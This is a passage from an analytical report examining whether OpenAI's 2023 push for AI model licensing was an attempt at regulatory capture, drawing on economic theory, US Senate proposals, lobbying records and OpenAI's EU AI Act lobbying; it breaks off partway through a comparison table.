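West also accused AI executives of delay, saying that they "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about artificial general intelligence. The Verge applied this criticism to Altman's remark that a licence was not for the models of 2023. Paul Barrett of New York University feared that AI companies would welcome regulation in general and then find fault with every specific bill, as social media companies had done, Axios reported in July 2023. Barrett's criticism is the easiest of those made in 2023 to test, because he predicted how companies would behave once a bill existed.

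Experts on AI policy seem to have worried more about weak rules than about barriers to competition. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One of the sceptics thought AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation, because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. Seventeen interviews, some arranged through the researchers' contacts, can't establish what the whole field believed, but they suggest that the founders' complaint got more attention in public than among specialists. Most of the interviewees also did not think American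 AI policy was captured at that point, when very little of it existed.

### A regulator without a licence

One critic of licensing was a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supported safety standards and a dedicated federal agency to enforce them, but opposed licensing.

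At the FCC he had found licences a "blunt instrument". Broadcasters had accepted duties to promote fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their frequencies, then got those duties weakened or removed while keeping the frequencies. The licences created near-monopolies, and the holders used their wealth to gain political power. He also doubted that an AI licence would work. The FCC has to hunt down pirate radio stations, one of which was a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Free open models would make "pirate AI" just as easy.

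Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody. Nothing similar limits the number of AI models, and an agency could license every developer that passed its tests. The gradual loss of the broadcasters' duties is more relevant to AI, because it required only that the industry care more about the rules than the public did, and not that frequencies be scarce. But this history counts against the proposed agency as well as the licence. If broadcasters could get the FCC to relax their duties over time, AI companies might get a new regulator to relax its standards, even if it issued no licences.

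Instead of licences, the article recommends standards for the effects of AI that would apply to every provider. The FCC does something similar with electronic products such as the Tickle Me Elmo doll, which have to meet limits on radio emissions however their makers design them. This approach would avoid creating a privileged group of licence holders. But it would also cover the small developers Altman wanted to exempt, so it would not necessarily be cheaper for them.

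Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) questioned whether a new agency was needed at all, warning that an AI "super-regulator" would duplicate or conflict with the many agencies that already had authority over some use of AI. It favoured outside audits under government oversight and reporting of harmful incidents, which would let officials check companies' claims without a large new staff. Neither measure would let the government stop a dangerous model before release, which was the main purpose of licensing.

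### From a fixed cost to a leader's profit

The argument that a licence would benefit OpenAI is that licences have a fixed cost, which burdens small firms more than large ones. Fewer firms would therefore enter the market, and the leaders' profits would rise.

A licence would cost money, though nobody knew how much, and it might cost OpenAI less than other companies. When Senator Kennedy asked Altman for a list of tests, Altman sent him a description of what OpenAI already did. If a regulator had required those practices for a licence, OpenAI would already have paid for most of them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want rules based on their existing practices, because such rules spare them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard.

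The second step is arithmetic, at least for costs that do not grow with the size of the company. The third and fourth need economic theory. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can gain by making its competitors less efficient, even if they all stay in business. They noted that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing. Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each additional unit, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the rule adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit, $2 to the price, and 50 cents to the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm then makes an extra $1.50 on every unit. It makes nothing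 extra if customers would stop buying rather than pay more.

A licence does not quite fit this model, because it costs the same however many customers a company has. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it gives companies no reason to raise prices unless a competitor leaves the market or never enters it. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed that a firm can profit from a rule that raises everyone's fixed costs, even when its own rise as much as its competitors'.

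A rule that raises every company's costs can still increase the profits of those that stay in the market. In a hypothetical market, three equal companies each earn $225 million a year before fixed costs of $150 million, which leaves each with a profit of $75 million. With only two companies sharing the customers and competing less fiercely, each would earn $400 million before fixed costs. If a new rule adds $75 million to each company's fixed costs, all three make nothing, so one leaves. The remaining two each earn $400 million, pay $225 million in fixed costs and keep $175 million, more than double their profit before the rule.

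If the rule had added only $50 million, all three companies would have stayed and each would have kept just $25 million. A fixed cost helps the leader only when it is high enough to drive out or keep out an important competitor. Hviid and Olczak also assume that the firm behind the rule stays in the market and that its competitors know it will. Those assumptions are reasonable for OpenAI, but it is less clear which important competitor would have left. Google and Meta could easily have paid for a licence. If a company with few customers had left, OpenAI would have gained little revenue, unless that company would otherwise have become a serious challenger.

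The last step is therefore the weakest, because it rests on a model and on a guess about companies that did not yet exist. The airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board are a reason for caution, since they had far stronger protection than Altman proposed and still did not earn unusually high profits.

### What a $20 million licence would do

The threshold matters more than any other detail. In an invented example, a licence costs $20 million a year. One company, Alder, has revenue of $1 billion and plans to spend $100 million on training its next model. Another, Birch, has revenue of $40 million and plans to spend $5 million. A real law would define the threshold by computing power or capability, but this example uses dollars because they are easier to follow.

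| Terms of the licence | Effect on Alder | Effect on Birch | Who gains on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs one | Pays 2% of revenue | Pays 50% of revenue | Alder, by a lot |
| Only for training that costs over $50 million | Pays 2% of revenue | Exempt | Birch, by a little |
| The same, but Birch now plans a $100 million model | Pays 2% of revenue | Pays $20 million on top of $100 million | Alder, by a little |
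| Only over $50 million, with a six-month review | Pays, and sells its model six months late | Exempt, and sells at once | Birch, perhaps by a lot |

The critics' argument is correct for the licence in the first row, which few start-ups could survive. Altman's proposal was closer to the licence in the second row because he wanted to exempt smaller models. The burden of that licence falls on the leading company.

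But an exemption protects Birch only while it stays small. If it wants to compete with Alder at the frontier, it has to pay as well. This is a modest barrier, because an investor who will risk $100 million on Birch's next model might well risk $120 million. The barrier shrinks as training gets more expensive, and the licence adds only 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulation could not be a meaningful barrier when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The higher the cost of a model, the less difference a licence makes, which undermines Crombie and Nicastro's argument that the huge cost of building a model already made entry difficult and that regulation would make it nearly impossible.

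The exemption could also disappear without a change in the law. Kapoor and Narayanan report that between 2012 and 2019 it became 44 times cheaper to train an image-recognition system to the same standard. At that rate costs halve about every 15 months, and a model that costs $50 million to train today would cost $5 million in a little over four years. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, Birch will then need a licence for a model it can build on its original budget. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep Birch exempt, but Birch could then release, without review, a model that lawmakers had once considered dangerous enough to license. Unless experience had shown such models to be harmless, the regulator would have to choose between safety and easy entry. Language models may not follow the same trend, but any steady decline in training costs would create this problem.

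A slow review can hurt the leader more than the fee does. If Alder expects its new model to bring in $400 million a year, a six-month wait costs it $200 million in sales, ten times the price of the licence. Meanwhile, Birch can improve its exempt model and win some of Alder's customers. How many it wins depends on how good a model can be without crossing the threshold. But if both companies need a licence, the wait is harder on Birch, which may run out of money before the review ends.

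Two senators who favoured licensing understood this difficulty but had no solution yet. Hawley told Axios that licensing would defeat its purpose if the rules were so onerous that only the biggest companies could comply. Blumenthal said there was a way to make compliance possible for companies with fewer resources, but did not say what it was.

### Large companies against it, and outsiders for it

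Several large AI companies did not want licensing, which is odd if it would have benefited them. Microsoft backed the idea, but IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, and IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle". In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched an alliance to promote open AI development. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, quotes Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, saying that raising fears about open-source innovation was "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach". He compared it to Microsoft's long opposition to free software that competed with Windows.

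This split doesn't show that OpenAI's reasons were innocent, because a rule that raises rivals' costs would likely anger large rivals too. Meta in particular had built its AI strategy on releasing models that others could download.

Support from outside OpenAI is better evidence that the licence had a public purpose. Marcus, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, wanted a government safety review before release. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who distrusted large technology companies, told The Verge that licensing might work, perhaps with licences for individual developers who train models above a threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly opposed the idea, so she was not promoting her employer's position.

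The safety argument for licensing does not depend on trusting OpenAI. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, its developer will bear only a tiny fraction of the harm, so developers have too little reason to be careful. Fines and damages come only after people have died, and a bankrupt company can't pay them. A government that wants to prevent the harm therefore needs the power to block a model's release.

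Opponents can reject this case without accusing anyone of bad faith, because some objections concern the design of a licence and apply whoever proposes it. Daniel Carpenter, who helped write the strict test for regulatory capture, examined drug-style approval for frontier models with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that a simple version would suit AI badly. The product that a regulator would be approving is hard to define, and the risks may spread from one system to another. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms either, whereas a drug company can run a trial and count the side effects.

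Ng went further and denied that the danger was serious. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a Senate forum, he estimated a 1 in 10 million chance that AI would take over and wipe out humanity within a century. He multiplied a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading system would go rogue, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Ng offered the calculation to illustrate a method, and the result is very sensitive to its inputs. Making each probability ten times higher would raise the result a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000.

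Much of the dispute about capture depends on this disagreement. If Ng is right about the risk, a licence reduces competition for almost no benefit, and it is natural to suspect a selfish motive. Ng accepted that some of the people who promoted such fears were sincere, but he thought large companies were exaggerating them to "pull up the ladder" behind them. If he is wrong about the risk, a licence may be justified despite the lost competition, whoever profits from it.

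Ng's alternative would also have been harder on OpenAI in the short run. He wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and compared a large model to a powerful electric motor, which can go into a car or a weapon. He also wanted stricter duties for companies with more users, because they can do more harm and can better afford to comply. A chatbot with 100 million users would have faced the strictest rules immediately, while Altman's licence would have applied only to its more capable successors.

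### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

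Andreessen applied the idea to AI in an essay in June 2023. According to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), the Baptists in his essay were people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers were companies that encouraged this fear to get rules that would hamper their competitors. The journalist thought the comparison worth considering, but criticised Andreessen for attacking weak versions of his opponents' arguments and for being too relaxed about the risks.

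The comparison cannot establish whether a rule is good, because bootleggers profit from a law against Sunday liquor sales whether or not it improves public health. Support from honest advocates such as Marcus also does not show that OpenAI lacked self-interest, since a self-interested company would welcome that support too.

Yandle later suggested a way to tell the two groups apart. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he wrote that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would never support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want to limit competition, not consumption. He found the same pattern in the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups, and also the producers of dirty eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost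 business to cleaner western coal. Yandle looked for signs such as exemptions for existing producers, tougher standards for new ones, and rules that require a particular technology.

Altman's proposal shows few of these signs. Its exemption for GPT-4 extended to any equally capable competitor. He asked for tests of what a model can do and did not ask the government to require OpenAI's methods. This counts only slightly in his favour because he gave so few details. Yandle's method works best on a text with definitions, dates and exemptions, and OpenAI did not offer such a text in 2023.

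The same person can be both a bootlegger and a Baptist. An executive may fear a dangerous model and also notice that the remedy would hurt a competitor, and may not know which thought came first. Evidence of one motive therefore does not rule out the other.

### Open-weight models

A licence would have been hardest on developers who give their models away, partly because of the price but also because they cannot recall a model once other people have copies. Axios reported a fear in 2023 that open models would be "the first casualty" of licensing, because a licence would probably require a single point of control. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said his company could be open about how its model performed and where it failed, but could not know exactly how people would use it. A small fee and a generous deadline would not help these developers meet a licence condition that required them to monitor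 users, block dangerous ones or recall the model.

Supporters of licensing rely on the same facts. Biden's executive order of October 2023 recognised that open weights bring large benefits for innovation, but also that users can remove a model's safeguards. Amodei has argued that developers of such models lose the ability to revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This loss of control makes an open-weight model unable to comply and a dangerous one hard to contain. An honest safety regulator and a company trying to eliminate free competitors could therefore write the same condition. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* similarly concludes that such rules are hard to distinguish from an attempt by established companies to capture as much value as possible.

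OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike open models. In March 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained why the company no longer shared its research as it once had. He expected safety to become a strong reason for secrecy, but said in an interview quoted by Mollman that it was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence about OpenAI's thinking, but it concerns the company's decision to keep its own models closed, not its reasons for wanting the government to license other people's.

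The effect of licensing on open models depends on the conditions a licence contains. Any model can be tested before release. The agency could remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as a malicious user would, and allow the release if the model still could not do serious harm. The only conditions an open-weight developer could not meet are duties that continue after release. Altman asked for both kinds of condition when he told the Senate that the agency should test models and be able to withdraw licences.

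Large companies release open models too. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness helps start-ups and independent researchers, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench their power. A giant that gives away a good model makes it harder for a start-up to charge for a similar one. In July 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI itself signed a letter, organised by Nvidia, in support of open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). By then the accusation of regulatory capture had outlasted the original proposal. LeCun had repeated it against Anthropic, as The Decoder reported in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was making it about new scrutiny of open models.

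Critics also argued that a later government could narrow Altman's exemptions. An agency that starts with five companies might extend its reach after an accident, or because its largest licence holders complain that exempt competitors have an unfair advantage. Altman himself had said that a compute threshold might have to go down. The critics' fear is reasonable for any new agency, but in 2023 there was no American AI agency to test it on. In early 2024, however, the experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had lobbied in Europe for the rules to apply to fewer developers, by trying to raise the compute threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models.

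## What became of the licensing proposal, and did OpenAI press for it?

Congress never passed a licensing law for AI models, and OpenAI seems to have done little to get one after the summer of 2023. It endorsed licensing in a comment to the Commerce Department that June, and several of its staff helped write a detailed paper on the idea in July. When two senators published a licensing plan in September, Microsoft backed it publicly, but OpenAI apparently took no public position. The government instead adopted voluntary promises and a duty to report, which lasted until January 2025.

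A company that expects to profit from a licensing requirement should be willing to spend time and money to get it, and so should one that fears what its next models could do. If OpenAI did not press for licensing, that would count against both the critics who said it wanted a barrier and Altman's own account of his reasons, and would better fit the charge of delay.

### Support in writing

In April 2023, a month before the Senate hearing, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023), including one that OpenAI sent on 12 June. Most of OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes the company's existing safety practices. It mentions licensing only in the last section, which supports "registration and licensing requirements"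 for future generations of the most capable models. Altman's written answers to Senator Kennedy on 22 June used much of the same wording.

In its comment, OpenAI suggested that developers might have to register a training run before it produced a model. It called its own unusually large use of computing a promising basis for extra duties on "actors like us", and asked the government to define the rules carefully enough that everyone could still "fairly compete and innovate". These requests were reasonable, but they don't show that OpenAI was sincere, because they would make a dishonest company look good too. The comment didn't include a numerical threshold, draft legal text or a preferred agency, so it gave Congress little to use in writing a law.

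A fuller version appeared in July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which sets out how a government might regulate the most capable models. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Others came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer, so the paper is not a statement of OpenAI's policy. Still, *Frontier AI Regulation* and OpenAI's comment both compare AI licensing to licensing in the same four industries, from air travel to banking, in the same order.

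Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as the strictest of several options, after voluntary certification and a regulator that could fine companies for breaking safety standards. They thought only the riskiest AI work could justify it, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They distinguished a licence to release a model, which would resemble drug approval, from a licence to develop one. A development licence might be necessary because thieves can steal a model before release, and because a developer can do a great deal with a model it never sells. To get one, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks before training began.

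This addressed a problem Altman had left open, that nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. The paper called for a definition that developers could apply in advance, and gave as one example a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which could fall according to a formula as algorithms became more efficient. But it did not commit to this or any other definition, and said that none of the options was fully satisfying.

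They also acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, that a regulator relying on industry for its expertise might be captured, and that officials might stretch the definition of a dangerous model over time. Their remedies included subsidies to help smaller developers comply, waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry, and powers to stop licence holders from abusing a dominant position. Proposing subsidies is some evidence of their good faith, because someone trying to keep competitors out would be unlikely to suggest them. This is weaker evidence of good faith by OpenAI, whose own comment did not mention subsidies.

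### Licences for data centres

Microsoft made a more specific proposal than OpenAI. On 25 May 2023, nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's *Governing AI* endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to carry it out. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, have each model tested internally and externally before release, and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold, despite its flaws, and moving to a capability threshold soon after.

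Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centres in which developers tested or ran these models. In written testimony that September, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2023), said that developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed cloud infrastructure. Microsoft sold cloud computing and had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips exclusively for OpenAI at its data centre in Iowa.

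Of the licensing ideas the two companies put forward in 2023, this one looks most like a way of raising rivals' costs. A developer with its own machines would have had to get a licence for them or rent from a company that already had one. The same would presumably have applied to anyone who wanted to run an open-weight model above the threshold, which would have removed much of the reason to download it. OpenAI supported the idea too, if briefly, calling licences for computing providers "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement".

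There is still a good safety argument for it. A model's parameters are a file that someone can quickly copy across a border, but a building full of specialised chips is hard to hide, so a government that wanted to enforce any rule on frontier models would probably start with the buildings.

Google also sold cloud computing and might have profited from such a rule, but it preferred to rely on existing regulators. In a policy paper published the week before Microsoft's, it asked governments to direct "sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes" to cover AI. Microsoft quoted this recommendation and agreed with it as far as applications were concerned. In its view, the Food and Drug Administration should judge AI in drug trials, for example, and the Federal Aviation Administration should judge AI in aircraft. Axios reported in July that IBM wanted "every agency to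 be an AI agency".

The companies therefore disagreed mainly about whether a general-purpose model needs its own regulator before anyone uses it for a particular purpose. Google's approach works well for a hospital's diagnostic software but less well for Larkfield's hypothetical model Heron, which might help a biology graduate grow a virus. No sectoral regulator is clearly responsible for Heron until someone misuses it, and by then the harm may have begun.

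### A Senate plan that covered GPT-4

OpenAI had potential allies in Congress. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as having supported an AI agency at the May hearing. Two days after the hearing, Welch and Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced a bill to create a federal regulator for digital platforms.

Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, published their own framework on 8 September, an outline for a law that put licensing first. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, according to the text quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that companies would have to test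 models for potential harm before releasing them and disclose problems that appeared later. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence, according to Inside Privacy's summary.

The senators also wanted companies to be liable when their products invaded people's privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public. Blumenthal told the subcommittee that people should be able to sue, in addition to any federal action. Other parts of the framework covered export controls, labels on AI-generated content and the protection of children.

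This was much closer to what Altman had described to Graham and Kennedy than anything else before Congress that year. One important difference was that Altman wanted to exempt models no more capable than those already on sale, while the senators behind this proposal gave GPT-4 as their example of a model that needed a licence.

| | Altman's proposal | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework |
|---|---|---|
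| OpenAI's GPT-4 | No licence | Licence |
| A start-up's first model as capable as GPT-4 | No licence | Licence |
| A more capable successor from either company | Licence | Licence |

The senators' framework would have burdened OpenAI immediately. Unlike Altman's version, it would also have required a licence from every start-up trying to catch up with GPT-4. A company that wanted to keep out competitors had good reason to prefer the senators' version if it could bear the lawsuits, but wanting to postpone its own obligations would have been a good reason to dislike it.

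The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Smith called it "a very strong and positive step in the right direction" and urged the senators to require licences for advanced models. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, accepted that some high-risk uses of AI might need stricter licensing. But he dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction" and warned against leaving AI tools in the hands of a few powerful firms.

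OpenAI did not testify, and no public statement from the company for or against the framework has surfaced. It may have shared its views privately. Altman was due the next day at a closed-door meeting on AI with the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, alongside Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (2023). OpenAI may also have felt that Altman's testimony in May had already made its position clear. But Microsoft had also published its position in May, and it still supported a specific plan in September.

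Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of 2023, but Congress had passed no licensing law by the end of 2024. Schumer and three colleagues eventually produced a broader AI plan but left most of the drafting of bills to Senate committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, closer to mandatory testing than to licensing. It would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems for government testing before release and penalise those that refused, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

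### Promises, then a duty to report

By the time the senators published their framework, the White House had chosen a softer approach. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI. As Smith summarised them, the companies promised to have testers try to make their models misbehave before release, share information about risks, guard against theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and publish their models' limitations. The promises applied to models more capable than those already released, such as GPT-4. Altman had proposed the same threshold for licences, but under the voluntary commitments no agency could stop a company that broke its promises.

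In its June comment, OpenAI had seen a role for similar voluntary commitments on testing, content labelling and user safety "even before new laws are fully implemented". The voluntary part of its advice became policy within six weeks, but licensing never did. Critics who accused the company of delay would have predicted this outcome. It is weak evidence of intent, however, because a White House can collect promises in a few weeks, while licensing needs an act of Congress.

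President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. The requirement combined registration with confidential disclosure. The order gave officials no power to refuse a model's release, even if they learned that it was dangerous.

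The order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was high enough to spare almost everyone. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below it. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million. A company with that much to spend could easily afford to file a report, so the order could hardly have kept a competitor out. *Frontier AI Regulation* also uses 10^26, but in a revision from November 2023, after the order, so the match doesn't show that the paper's OpenAI authors supplied the number.

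The order also led to a second NTIA consultation, on open-weight models. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its March 2024 reply that progress "relies on innovation and free market competition". The tone differs from that of the June 2023 comment, but the NTIA was asking a different question, so the sentence does not show that OpenAI had retreated from licensing.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the only compulsory federal rule on frontier models to come out of the 2023 debate, after less than fifteen months.

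### What OpenAI spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter what they spend and which issues and bills they discuss. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, the year it called for licensing, and $1.76 million in 2024. It spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) put the second quarter of 2026 at $1.2 million. OpenAI therefore spent more than eight times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2023.

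These are small sums for a large technology company. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had "hardly spent time in Washington just years ago". POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that spending across the AI industry jumped again in the third quarter. Meta's $5.9 million was the most of any large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

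The bills that OpenAI listed do not suggest that it campaigned for a licence. For the last quarter of 2024, it listed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a government centre for AI research, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which dealt with shared standards and tests. Neither bill would have required developers to get permission for anything.

A lobbying budget of $260,000 is very little for a company trying to win a valuable barrier to competition from Congress, but OpenAI may not have needed more in 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, could dine with dozens of lawmakers in one evening, and Microsoft, which had much longer experience in Washington, was arguing for the same licence. By 2025, when OpenAI was spending far more on lobbying, Altman had turned against requiring government approval before models are released.

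Lobbying reports also leave out a great deal. Companies do not have to disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how much they spent on each one. An executive who lobbies only occasionally need not register as a lobbyist. Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, and neither does a reply to an agency's public request for comments, so OpenAI's two clearest appeals for licensing, at the May hearing and in the NTIA comment, would not have counted. Federal reports also exclude lobbying of state governments and lobbying in Brussels.

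The reports also can't measure influence over how lawmakers think. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and argued that senators had absorbed the industry's assumptions, above all that nobody could stop or slow the development of AI. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen. But four months after hearing Altman, he and Hawley proposed to license a product that Altman had wanted to exempt, so the industry's influence over them had limits.

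Companies can also work through trade groups. OpenAI is a partner of one, Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government. Lobbying totals also exclude election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors, including OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, had together given over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections.

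## Did OpenAI's conduct on the EU AI Act contradict its Senate testimony?

Eight months before Altman asked the Senate to license future AI models, OpenAI asked European officials for lighter rules on its existing ones. The requests do not directly contradict each other, because they concerned different models. But OpenAI's record in Europe gives little sign that it was eager to be regulated. It tried to narrow the most ambitious AI law then under negotiation, accepted the law's duties once they were unavoidable, and kept asking for simpler rules.

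### What the "high risk" label meant

The EU AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021 without mentioning general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024). The draft listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing students, and classed systems intended for them as "high-risk". Providers of these systems would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. They would also need a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system met the requirements, and would have to repeat it after every substantial change.

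GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling in 2022, did not fit this scheme. One customer might use it to write advertisements and another to rank job applicants. If the law classified products only by use, only the second customer's product would be high risk. If the law classified GPT-3 itself as high risk, OpenAI would have to meet the strict duties for both uses.

Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for TIME, that Microsoft and Google argued the duties should fall on the company that chose a risky use. ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, replied that providers could reasonably try to foresee how people would use their systems, an approach already common in EU product safety law. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, cited ALLAI's warning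 that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act could stifle innovation. The warning has some merit, because a small company that builds a hiring tool on GPT-3 can't retrain the model or inspect its training data, so it might have to answer for faults that only OpenAI could fix.

### The 2022 white paper

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which TIME obtained through freedom of information requests, the employees were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high risk. An official who knew about the discussions told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

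OpenAI responded that September in a seven-page white paper for officials at the Commission and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. TIME published the paper on 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's Senate hearing. Nobody had reported on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe until then, so the senators probably didn't know about it at the hearing.

OpenAI made four main requests in the white paper. The most important concerned a draft from the Council's French presidency, which exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. A provider would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this condition would encourage companies to avoid looking for misuse. It wanted a provider to keep the exemption if it ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system,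 and took reasonable measures against the risks it found.

The objection was sound, since any company that studies misuse will find reasons to expect it. But the new wording would have let OpenAI avoid the high-risk duties largely by continuing what it already did. It also suited OpenAI better than developers of open-weight models. OpenAI explained in the same document that it could vet customers and stop repeated abuse because customers used GPT-3 through its own interface. A developer whose model anyone can download lacks that control. Yandle advised looking for self-interest in the details of a rule, and this detail is the closest thing to an entry barrier in the white paper. It is a weak example, because OpenAI asked only for "reasonable" measures, which a regulator could have interpreted generously for open models.

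OpenAI's second request was to drop a clause that two committees of the European Parliament had proposed in April 2022. The clause would have classified a system as high risk if it produced text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", which almost any fluent language model does. OpenAI preferred to rely on a separate article of the Act that required companies to disclose when content was AI-generated.

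The third request was to let companies make safety fixes without a new conformity assessment. If a fix caused harm, the company would reverse it and have it assessed before trying again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessments might not apply to it as a provider of general-purpose systems, though they could apply to products that it or its customers built.

Finally, OpenAI wanted narrower definitions of high-risk uses in hiring and education, so that drafting a job description or an exam question for a person to edit would not count as high risk. OpenAI agreed that a system should be high risk if it made hiring decisions or was a main input to them. It also wanted officials to be able to add newly discovered high-risk uses quickly, and to remove uses that had proved safe.

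Daniel Leufer of the digital rights organisation Access Now read the document for TIME and summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let the EU make them a legal minimum. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI proposed making misuse assessments and safeguards legal conditions of the exemption. Still, providers would have judged for themselves, at least at first, whether they met those conditions. OpenAI did not propose a licence, an outside audit or any special rules for more powerful models.

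### Which requests came true?

The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. It resembled what OpenAI had asked for in several respects.

| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Parliament's text in June 2023 |
|---|---|
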